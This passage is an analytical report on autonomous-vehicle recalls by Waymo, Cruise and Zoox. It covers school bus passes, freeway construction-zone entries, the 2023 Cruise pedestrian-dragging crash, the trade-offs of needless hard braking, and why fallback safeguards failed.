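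It is still an incomplete measure. March to early November includes the summer vacation, leaving roughly five months of school. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation, and few districts may have as many cameras as Austin. Even so, the claim may be compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could have clustered between November 2025 and March 2026.

NTSB's final report may explain more. NTSB opened its investigation in early 2026, and the safety expert Philip Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the report would take 12 to 24 months from that start.

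### Do human drivers do better?

In January 2026, Waymo said it was confident that its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to Carrier Management (2026). It added that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. A month earlier, it had said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

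The pedestrian figure covers injuries on all kinds of streets. It is good evidence about Waymo's overall safety but does not measure how often its cars pass stopped school buses. The thousands of weekly encounters are more relevant, but a comparison also requires the number of violations and both figures for human drivers.

The Austin school district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district began using them to issue citations. Waymo's 24 violations occurred over about half a school year, a rate of about 48 a year, or 0.7% of the total. Waymo's cars passed illegally less often than the average driver if they made up more than about 1 in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin, and more often if they made up less.

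In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that figure, investigators could calculate how often Waymo's cars passed stopped buses, but they would need a similar estimate for human drivers to compare the two. Human drivers do not set a high standard, since five of them passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street.

Tickets also affect human drivers and robotaxis differently. A $300 ticket may make a driver more careful the next time, and Hafezizadeh attributed the drop in Austin's violations partly to fewer repeat offenders. A ticket mailed to Waymo doesn't change how its cars drive until engineers find the cause and change the software.

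## Why did robotaxis enter closed freeway lanes and cross lane lines?

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. The company repaired the software in June, but its cars entered construction zones at least 11 more times in October and November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo filed another recall before it had finished a remedy. Zoox had a similar but milder problem on city streets in 2025, when its cars crossed lane lines 62 times without needing to.

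### Past the signs and between the cones

On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Waymo cars did the same five more times on April 19. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had not recognized the signs.

Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its map and routed its cars to other ramps. Its Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made its fleet better at learning of closures and responding to them.

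By May 18, Waymo's cars were on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, where seven of them entered lanes with active construction. The cars drove between cones that closed off the lane next to theirs. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said the trouble began near where "the lanes were kind of all merging" (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes what may have been the same ride, in which a Waymo sped through a construction zone with a couple on board and the police behind it.

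Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on a recall on June 8. Recall 26E-035 covered 3,871 cars, all of which had the fifth-generation system and could use freeways without a driver.

### Two causes that are hard to separate

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said its cars had given too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards" (a planning error), had not recognized the construction zone (a perception error), or both.

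A construction zone is hard to recognize because little of it physically blocks the way. A sign may be the only visible difference between a closed ramp and an open one, and the software has to follow that sign even when its map shows the ramp as open. Cones are easy to detect individually, but crews on fast roads place them several car lengths apart, so software that only checks for obstacles will find plenty of room to drive between them. The software has to connect the cones into a line and treat everything behind that line as off limits.

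The planning error is less obvious. Waymo did not say which hazards its cars were avoiding, but merging trucks and suddenly slowing traffic are likely examples. Moving into an empty lane is normally a good way to avoid either. A closed lane is also empty, so a planner designed to keep the car away from other vehicles could choose it.

The two errors can also combine. Suppose a truck is merging into the robotaxi's lane. Braking hard has a penalty of 5 because the car behind might hit the robotaxi. Moving into the next lane has a penalty of 0 if that lane is open and 20 if it is closed. If the software estimates only a 20% chance that the cones close the lane, the expected penalty for moving over is 4. That is lower than the penalty for braking, so the planner drives between the cones.

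Better recognition would prevent this. If the software gave a 90% chance that the lane was closed, the expected penalty would be 18 and the planner would brake. A stricter ranking would also prevent it. If the penalty for entering a closed lane were 100, the expected penalty would be 20 even if the software were still only 20% sure. Engineers could reasonably blame either the low probability or the low penalty, which may be why Waymo wrote "and/or".

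However, a stricter ranking with a penalty of 100 would make the planner brake hard whenever it calculated more than a 5% chance that the lane was closed. Most of those lanes would be open, and drivers behind would not expect the braking.

### What Waymo changed in June

Waymo began installing new software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and finished updating its driverless cars on June 29. It also changed how it ran the fleet. Most of the changes work only if something else happens first.

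| Change | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | Signs, cones or equipment that the sensors can detect |
| Higher priority for avoiding construction zones | The software recognizing the zone |
| Lower speed in a possible construction zone | The software detecting that it may be in one |
| Better response to emergency vehicles there | The software detecting that it may be in one |
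| Better handling of planned closures | Waymo knowing about the closure in advance |
| More remote assistance after an entry | The car or the staff noticing the entry |

The lower speed is useful because the software can apply it as soon as it detects a possible lane closure. A car at 65 mph that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 69 meters to stop. At 35 mph it needs about 22 meters. Slowing down would not keep the car out of the closed lane, but it would give the car much more room to stop for a worker or a parked truck.

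Still, three of the software changes don't help if the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Information about planned closures could help, but it may not cover a crew that starts early or moves its cones during the night. The repair therefore depended heavily on better recognition of closed lanes.

### Eleven more entries

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, according to Wilkins. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On November 9, three cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

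The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the November update mainly kept cars away from closures, perhaps through routing, and did less to help them recognize a closed lane at close range. If so, it resembled Waymo's April measures, which also came before another cluster of entries into closed lanes.

The three cars were probably the ones that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described to Newsweek. The DMV said three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

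These entries show that the June repair did not solve the problem, but they are weak evidence of whether it helped. Waymo's reports list 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Comparing those two periods suggests almost no improvement, but if there were no entries between late June and the end of September, the average since Waymo returned to freeways was about 0.6 a week, compared with 2.4 a week in the spring. Waymo also mentioned "other events" in its June report without counting them. The number of entries also depends on how far the cars drove on freeways while crews were working, which Waymo has not published.

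Fifteen of the 24 entries also happened on just three days (five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9). As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, cars with the same software probably made the same mistake at the same closure. Rerouting the rest of the fleet helps only if the first car detects that the road is closed.

After the June recall, the safety expert Philip Koopman criticized Waymo for relying on quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he counted the April measures as the third quick fix that was followed by more incidents, after those for flooded roads and school buses. He argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on April 11 and been ready to stop driving without waiting for more incidents. Waymo has not said what its staff did between April 11 and the committee's first meeting nine days later.

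Koopman's criticism looks stronger after November, when three cars entered closed lanes within three days of another update. But Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of each spring cluster. Its larger mistake was returning to freeways each time with measures that proved inadequate.

It is also hard to tell how dangerous the entries were. Waymo reported no collisions in any of the 24, but 24 is a small sample. If each entry independently had a 10% chance of leading to a collision, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none. The clusters weaken the evidence further, because several cars that drove through the same zone on the same day faced similar conditions.

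### California's freeway ban

The day after the Highway 101 entries, a Waymo tried to overtake police officers slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers.

The officers were running what the California Highway Patrol calls a traffic break. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in traffic farther ahead, where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. There may be no cones or signs, so drivers have to work out from the patrol car's movements that the lanes beside it are temporarily closed, even though they look empty.

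In June, Waymo improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in places the software identifies as possible construction zones. That change might not have applied on Interstate 280, because a traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of freeway. A traffic break also leaves the road around the patrol car clear, so a robotaxi might drive into it as it might into a closed lane.

The DMV restricted Waymo on November 11, two days after the Highway 101 entries, and announced the decision on November 17. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The restriction applies to both of Waymo's permits, for driverless testing and for regular service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

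Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Unlike a recall, the ban prevents Waymo from deciding alone when to return to freeways in California. In June, Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it started installing the repair, before it had updated every car. The California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Outside California, Waymo's pause is voluntary.

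### Was it the same fault?

Waymo filed recall 26E-086 for 4,488 cars on November 19. It said that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal. Waymo had no final remedy at that point, so keeping the cars off freeways was the only protection.

Wilkins quotes a more specific description of the fault, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes these words to the DMV but links them to Waymo's recall report, so they are probably Waymo's own. They suggest that poor recognition, one of the two causes given in the June recall, was still a problem in the fall.

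The quoted words do not include the ranking of other freeway hazards, which Waymo may have fixed in June. But "failing to avoid" could also describe a car that detected the closure and gave it too little weight, so a planning error is still possible.

The June recall concerned construction zones, while the November recall concerns closed lanes, which could also include lanes police closed after a crash, and adds cars with Waymo's newer sixth-generation system. According to Wilkins, the fall entries involved both generations, so a fault in one particular sensor or computer is an unlikely explanation.

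A later software release may also have introduced a new fault, as one had with the school buses. The list of entries in the November recall starts on October 1, which would fit a release in September, but Waymo may have chosen that date as the start of its review. Most likely, the June repair improved the software's recognition of closures without making it reliable, and in the fall the cars entered closed lanes that the new software still missed.

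### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo filed its recall on manual traffic control the same day, also for 4,488 cars. In manual traffic control, a police officer or another authorized person directs vehicles by hand, for example when the traffic lights have failed. Waymo's cars did not always stay stopped when such a person signaled them to wait.

The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing a repair on November 6.

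Cruise's software had similar trouble with a hidden section of a bus, and Zoox's with a fallen rider. When an officer signals a car to stop, the car has to remember the instruction as well as the officer's position. A car that obeys a raised hand only while its sensors detect it could drive off once the hand is hidden, even if it still knows exactly where the officer is standing.

Suppose the traffic light is green but an officer is holding the robotaxi back so that an ambulance can cross. A bus drives between them and hides the officer for three seconds. If the software discards the officer's instruction when it can no longer detect the officer, only the green light remains and the car starts moving. Accelerating at 1.5 meters per second squared, it travels almost 7 meters before the bus has passed, enough to put it in the intersection.

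The car should instead wait until the officer signals it to go. Waymo's school bus repair applied the same principle by keeping cars stopped for as long as the bus showed its signals. This is simpler with a bus, because the driver switches off the lights and folds in the stop arm when the children are clear. An officer may walk away once the traffic lights work again, and a car that waited for a final wave would block the street. The software therefore needs a way to tell whether an officer has left or is only hidden from view.

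A robotaxi also needs rules for whose directions to follow. Hogan asks what it should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. Pranksters could send it into cross traffic if it followed everyone's directions, but if it followed only people in familiar uniforms, it might ignore a city worker or firefighter authorized to direct it.

Hogan connects these situations to the traffic break on Interstate 280. In both, people replace the normal rules with temporary ones that they convey only through gestures or how they drive. Waymo can add a planned closure to its map, but not an officer who steps into the road.

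### Zoox's 62 lane crossings

On August 26, 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data for similar events. By December 5, it had found 62 cases, about four a week, in which its cars had partly or fully crossed a lane line at or near an intersection without needing to. Zoox told NHTSA that none led to a collision.

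Zoox's cars crossed lane lines when they should have waited or taken another path. Some then stopped in front of the oncoming lane, where another driver might not notice them in time. Zoox named three causes, each affecting a different part of the driving task.

Mislabeling double-parked vehicles is a perception error. Zoox did not say what the software got wrong, but it most likely labeled a car waiting at a red light as double-parked. The robotaxi would then pull out to pass the waiting car and have no room to return to its lane because of other cars ahead.

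If a robotaxi's route unexpectedly changes from straight ahead to a left turn 30 meters before an intersection, the car has almost no time to move over and may cut across a line or turn too wide. At 25 mph, it covers that distance in less than 3 seconds. Skipping the turn and going around the block would add only a minute or two, so a planner that still tries to make the turn gives the route too much priority.

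The remaining cause was "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic in intersections". A robotaxi may enter an intersection on a green light just before the traffic ahead stops. If it stays in its lane, it will block the cross street when the lights change. It can clear the intersection by moving forward into a neighboring lane, but then it crosses a line and may face oncoming cars. It would be better for the robotaxi to wait before the intersection until there is room on the far side.

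This resembles the ranking error on Waymo's freeways. In both cases, the software was trying to do something sensible, such as avoid a hazard or keep a cross street clear, but broke a more important rule. The school bus recall had the same pattern.

Waymo took its cars off freeways soon after each spring cluster, whereas Zoox kept its cars driving for almost four months between the first crossing and the complete repair. Zoox's cars were traveling more slowly than Waymo's, and the company was discussing with NHTSA how frequent and severe the crossings were during that time.

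The crossings had three causes, so Zoox could not stop them with one correction. On November 7 it released software that addressed some of the causes, and on December 19 it installed another update on all 332 affected vehicles still in use on public roads. Its count of 62 crossings includes the four weeks after the November release. Zoox did not say how many happened in those weeks or how many each cause produced, so outsiders cannot tell how much the November update helped.

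## When did a protective response itself cause the harm?

Robotaxis brake hard or pull over to prevent harm, but four recalls followed cases in which these responses contributed to it. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn and another car hit it. In October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise and Zoox later filed recalls over needless hard braking that had led to rear-end collisions.

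### The car that stopped in the middle of a turn

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left in San Francisco without a green arrow. An oncoming car was traveling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path.

Cruise's cars had a safety feature called the reflexive planner, which could brake hard to avoid a severe frontal collision. Before one crash, it stopped a robotaxi partway through a turn. Another car then left a turn lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the robotaxi's right rear side. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

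The reflexive planner relied on a forecast that the other car would turn, in which case stopping would have been sensible. The forecast was wrong, and stopping left the back of the robotaxi in the other car's way. A car moving at 5 meters per second takes 0.8 seconds to clear the last 4 meters of a lane.

Cruise told NHTSA that the car had to choose between two risks and chose the one that looked less serious at the time. It also said that the police had found the other driver most at fault, and that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. A single incident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, because the count is statistically compatible with anything from about one incident in 22,000 turns to one in several million.

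Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making these turns and reduced its service area. On July 6 it released new software, which it said would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The update improved the software's predictions, among other things, but Cruise did not mention any change to when the reflexive planner brakes.

The recall, 22E-072, covered 80 vehicles and came before the sixteen recalls the three companies have filed since 2023. Cruise called the crash a "singular, exceptional event", while NHTSA said an improper response by the driving system can increase the risk of a crash, according to Euronews (2022).

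### The crash of October 2, 2023

Most of the public evidence about Cruise's worst crash comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, on how Cruise dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical appendix.

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A pedestrian then started to cross the street on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

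The table combines Exponent's timings with speeds from Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| -7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| -5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| -4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 mph |
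| -2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| -0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 meters ahead | 18.4 mph |
| -0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 mph |

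The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's software correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the robotaxi's lane before the car reached her, so the robotaxi kept accelerating and more than doubled its speed while she was in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Slowing down would also have left more time to react when she came back.

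The software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before they collided, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Cruise employees later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) replied in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that cars can foreseeably throw pedestrians into other lanes.

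Cruise wrote in January 2024 that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent's figures show that this was only just true from the moment she landed. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 meters per second squared needs 4.8 meters to stop. She was 6.6 meters away, which left about 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond and no time for the software to confirm what it had detected. Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would have prevented the collision, but the actual command came half a second later.

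When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi was more than 20 meters from where it would later hit her, and it could have stopped in less than half that distance. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings, unless Exponent was allowing for a long delay. It estimated that human drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so many drivers would probably have hit her too.

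### Why the robotaxi pulled over

Cruise's collision detection subsystem determined what the car did after a crash. Cruise redacted many details, but Exponent's description shows the main steps:

1. The subsystem compared data from several sources with a changing threshold to determine whether something had hit the car.
2. It sorted the object into one of two groups, either motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. It put anything unidentified in the second group.
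3. It estimated whether the impact was at the front, the rear, the left or the right.
4. It used these results to estimate how serious the collision was and chose a response. For a collision with a person at the front, this was an emergency stop. For one at the side, the car could pull over into the outermost lane.

The second step worked. The software could no longer classify the pedestrian, but it still treated the unidentified object in its path as a possible person.

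The third step failed. To locate the impact, the subsystem used the object's tracked position just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the car blocked its lidar's view of all but one raised leg, which was bent toward the neighboring lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

A milder response to side impacts is reasonable in some cases, because someone who walks into a car's rear door is probably not in front of its wheels. But this response depends on locating the person correctly, which is hardest when they are lying against the car or under it.

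A second error, in Cruise's map, also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even after a side impact. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. Cruise did not mention the map in its recall report, which names only the collision detection subsystem as the recalled component.

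Her feet and lower legs were also in view of a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Five seconds too late

The robotaxi requested remote assistance but started pulling over before remote staff connected. It was stationary for only 0.05 seconds, and staff connected within five seconds of the impact. One remote employee saw the pedestrian on the hood in delayed video and heard the bumps.

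Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over so quickly because residents and city officials had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic. The public version of Exponent's analysis gives only the general aim of reaching a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

Waiting would probably have carried little risk on this street. In a separate investigation of Cruise, NHTSA looked at cars that had stopped and stayed put. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that none of those incidents caused a crash or an injury, but that the danger depends heavily on where the car stops. A car stuck in a freeway lane is in much more danger than one on a street with a 25 mph limit. A sensible rule could account for location, but moving a car with a person underneath is dangerous on any road.

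### The sensor that had not failed

The robotaxi might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet if a diagnostic error had not stopped it. Her body resisted the car's movement and made the left front wheel spin. The left rear wheel also began to turn at a different rate from the others. The car's diagnostics registered the mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to notes on the Quinn Emanuel report by the blogger Dan Luu. That diagnosis triggered a stop, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

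The diagnostic was wrong about the cause, since the sensor was working, but it stopped the car when the software meant to protect pedestrians had failed to. It helped by chance, because the trapped pedestrian affected the wheels much as a hardware fault would.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It also checked the car's maintenance records. On the morning of the crash, the car had issued a request to recalibrate a camera, and technicians cleaned the sensors and completed the tests before noon. Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiency.

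Cruise hired Exponent and supplied its data, and Stanford CIS (2024) described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman recommends assuming that the report presents the facts as favorably to Cruise as possible. Even so, several of its findings are damaging to the company, including the half-second delay and the mislabeled map.

### One crash per 10 to 100 million miles

On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it because they considered the crash too rare to justify a shutdown. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for another three weeks.

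During that time, Cruise briefed regulators without mentioning that its car had dragged the pedestrian. It played or tried to play a video showing the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted several of the meetings. Cruise's first two written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise paused driverless operation everywhere.

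On the day of the pause, Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that its collision detection subsystem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the 950 recalled cars had each averaged 100 miles a day, together they would have driven 95,000 miles a day. Such a collision would then have happened about once every three and a half months at the higher estimated rate, or about once every three years at the lower one.

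The crash fits the high end of Cruise's estimate better. Quinn Emanuel described it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles would be about 39% if the true rate were one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one per 100 million. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the risk, because Cruise made the estimate only after a crash had happened.

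Cruise filed recall 23E-086 "in an abundance of caution" and said that with its new software, the car would have stayed still on October 2. The recalled software dated back to October 2021, so the wrong response had been possible for two years.

The repair addressed what the car did after the impact, but NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out, more broadly, whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The agency identified five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and wrote that the car had tried to avoid the collision each time. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA closed the case because of the recall and because Cruise no longer had cars on public roads. It did not publicly conclude whether the car should have accelerated toward someone in a crosswalk.

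### Hard braking and the vehicle behind

By the time of the pedestrian crash, NHTSA had been investigating Cruise for almost ten months over a different protective response. It had received three reports of Cruise cars braking hard as another road user approached quickly from behind, followed by a rear-end collision. Cruise eventually gave three possible causes:

- The software wrongly predicted what a vehicle or cyclist close behind would do next.
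- The other road user was so close that the sensors measured its position less precisely.
- The software reacted to a danger ahead that did not exist.

Hard braking is a particularly poor response to the first two, because it usually makes a collision with something behind the car more likely. Recall 24E-067 covered all 1,194 cars in Cruise's American fleet and software going back to June 2021. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related. NHTSA counted ten that Cruise's cars had contributed to, and a vulnerable road user was injured in four of them.

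Zoox recalled 258 vehicles (recall 25E-019) after two crashes within four days. On April 24, 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake ran into it. On April 28, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic in San Francisco came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle. According to Zoox, the software incorrectly predicted a collision as the rider moved from left to right behind the vehicle, and it braked hard.

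Shepardson and Sophia report in *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* that, according to Zoox, the first problem arises when a cyclist is in or near a crosswalk and the traffic light has just turned green. The car has some reason to brake then, because the cyclist may still be crossing. But the braking surprises a motorcyclist behind who expects traffic to start moving.

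Suppose a motorcyclist is following 8 meters behind a robotaxi, both traveling at 25 mph. The robotaxi brakes at 7 meters per second squared, and the rider reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. The motorcycle hits the robotaxi at about 15 mph. If the robotaxi had braked at 3 meters per second squared, the rider could have stopped without hitting it. Softer braking could prevent some of these collisions, but the robotaxi would need more room to stop if the danger ahead was real.

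A human safety driver does not necessarily prevent crashes caused by needless hard braking. Both Zoox vehicles had a safety driver, as did the Cruise cars in the three original reports. Koopman argues that a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging, and this seems right, because the driver could have kept the car still after the impact. But a driver has much less time to respond to needless braking, because the vehicle behind may hit the car before the driver realizes there is no good reason to brake.

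Afterwards, Zoox updated its software and gave its safety drivers and remote staff extra training, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had occurred again or ever affected its driverless robotaxis.

### What a false alarm costs

Developers have to choose how much evidence the software needs before it brakes hard. A simple way to reduce false alarms is to require several detections in a row. Suppose the software checks ten times a second and each check has a 1% chance of a false detection. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given checks are all wrong is one in a million. But the two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 18 mph travels 1.6 meters.

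On October 2, 2023, any delay after the pedestrian landed would have led to a collision. Koopman connects Cruise's half-second delay to the trade-off between false alarms and fast reactions. If the software had commanded braking 0.3 seconds earlier, the car would have hit her at about 12 mph instead of 18.6.

Cruise was updating its software throughout 2023 to reduce unexpected braking. There is no public evidence that these updates slowed the car's reaction on October 2, but the timing shows how reducing unexpected braking can conflict with preventing slow reactions.

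The table uses invented detection rates to show the trade-off. It assumes a fleet encounters 100 real emergencies and one million harmless situations that resemble them. It also assumes one in 760 needless stops leads to a crash, which is roughly the ratio of crashes to hard-braking events in NHTSA's Cruise data.

| Setting | Emergencies missed | Needless hard stops | Crashes from needless stops | Total crashes |
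|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes only when nearly certain | 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Brakes when fairly certain | 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Brakes at the first sign of danger | 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 14 |

The most sensitive setting misses the fewest emergencies but causes more crashes in total than the middle one, because harmless situations, which can trigger false alarms, are much more common than real emergencies. The best setting also depends on how serious each kind of crash is. Hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than being bumped from behind, which is a reason to accept some false alarms, but a rear-end collision can badly injure a motorcyclist.

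The real ratio could be very different from one in 760, because NHTSA selected the 7,632 hard-braking events by criteria such as how quickly the car slowed, regardless of whether braking was appropriate. Needless stops may be more dangerous than necessary ones, since other drivers can't see a reason to expect them.

Developers can also reduce both kinds of error at once by making the software better at telling real emergencies from harmless situations. Cruise said its updates improved perception, prediction and planning and significantly reduced the risk of unexpected braking. Outsiders cannot judge the repair as a whole, because the public documents do not show whether the cars also became better or worse at braking for real emergencies.

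### When is needless braking a defect?

Cruise and Zoox disputed that their cars' needless braking was a safety defect. Zoox argued that it was rare and unlikely to do much harm. Cruise told NHTSA in February 2024 that unexpected braking was much less common in its cars than among human drivers. When Cruise filed the recall that August, it wrote that it still disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and was filing to resolve the investigation.

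NHTSA held that unexpected hard braking increases the risk of a crash and that the companies' cars had contributed to collisions. It counted four collisions for Zoox, including one that the company did not have to report under the standing order on crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation after the recall and cited Zoox's data showing that the software update had resolved the problem.

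Cruise and NHTSA disagreed partly about what to compare. Cruise compared its cars with human drivers, which helps judge whether robotaxis make roads safer overall. NHTSA focused on one behavior that had contributed to injuries and that the company could correct. A car can brake without need less often than people do and still have a fault worth repairing. Cruise's comparison also left out how well the driver behind can anticipate the braking, and the company did not publish its data with the recall.

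The companies' argument about rarity is stronger for the 2022 left turn than for Cruise's hard braking. The left turn involved a single crash and a speeding driver in the wrong lane, while several different errors caused the same dangerous hard braking over more than two years.

NHTSA does not treat all needless braking as grounds for a recall. For more than four years, it investigated complaints that Teslas slowed down for no apparent reason while their driver-assistance features were on, a problem known as "phantom braking". It closed the case in June 2026 without a recall (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026).

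| Company | Vehicles | Incidents counted | Crashes | Crashes with injuries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 | Recall |
| Zoox | 258 | Total not published | 4 | 3 | Recall |
| Tesla | 695,000 | 25,900 reported incidents | 0 | 0 | No recall |

The incident counts are not comparable, because Tesla's includes owners' complaints while Cruise's comes from its cars' braking data. The crash counts better explain the different outcomes. NHTSA cited the lack of collisions and a "low demonstrated hazard" when it closed the Tesla case, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

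The Teslas also usually slowed by only 10 to 20 mph, and their drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. A passenger in a driverless robotaxi cannot do that, so its needless braking has to be rarer or gentler to be equally safe.

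## Why did the fallback layers not stop these errors?

When a robotaxi makes one of these errors, several layers might still stop it, including its diagnostics, a second check on its path and its remote staff. There are four plausible explanations for why they didn't:

- The diagnostics found nothing wrong, so no alarm triggered a fallback.
- The safeguard relied on the same mistaken picture of the scene as the main software.
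- The safeguard checked for collisions, while the car was breaking a road rule or heading into another kind of hazard.
- The car had no simple way to stop safely.

For fourteen of the sixteen recalls, the table shows which of these explanations fit. Waymo's two freeway recalls share a row. The table omits the two recalls over needless braking because the car's protective response was the problem. "Yes" means the explanation fits. "Stated" means the answer comes from the company's recall report or another account the company gave or released, and "inferred" means the events make the answer likely.

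| Case | No alarm | Same mistaken picture | Outside a collision check's scope | No simple safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, bus | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | No (stated) | No (inferred) |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | No (stated) | Yes (stated) | No (stated) | No (stated) |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | No (stated) | No (inferred) |
| Waymo, pole | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (stated) | No (inferred) |
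| Waymo, gates and chains | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | No (stated) | No (inferred) |
| Zoox, driveway | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | No (stated) | Partly (stated) |
| Zoox, fallen rider | Unknown | Unknown | No (stated) | No (stated) |
| Zoox, smoke | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Partly (inferred) | No (stated) |
| Waymo, flood | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Yes (inferred) | Unknown |
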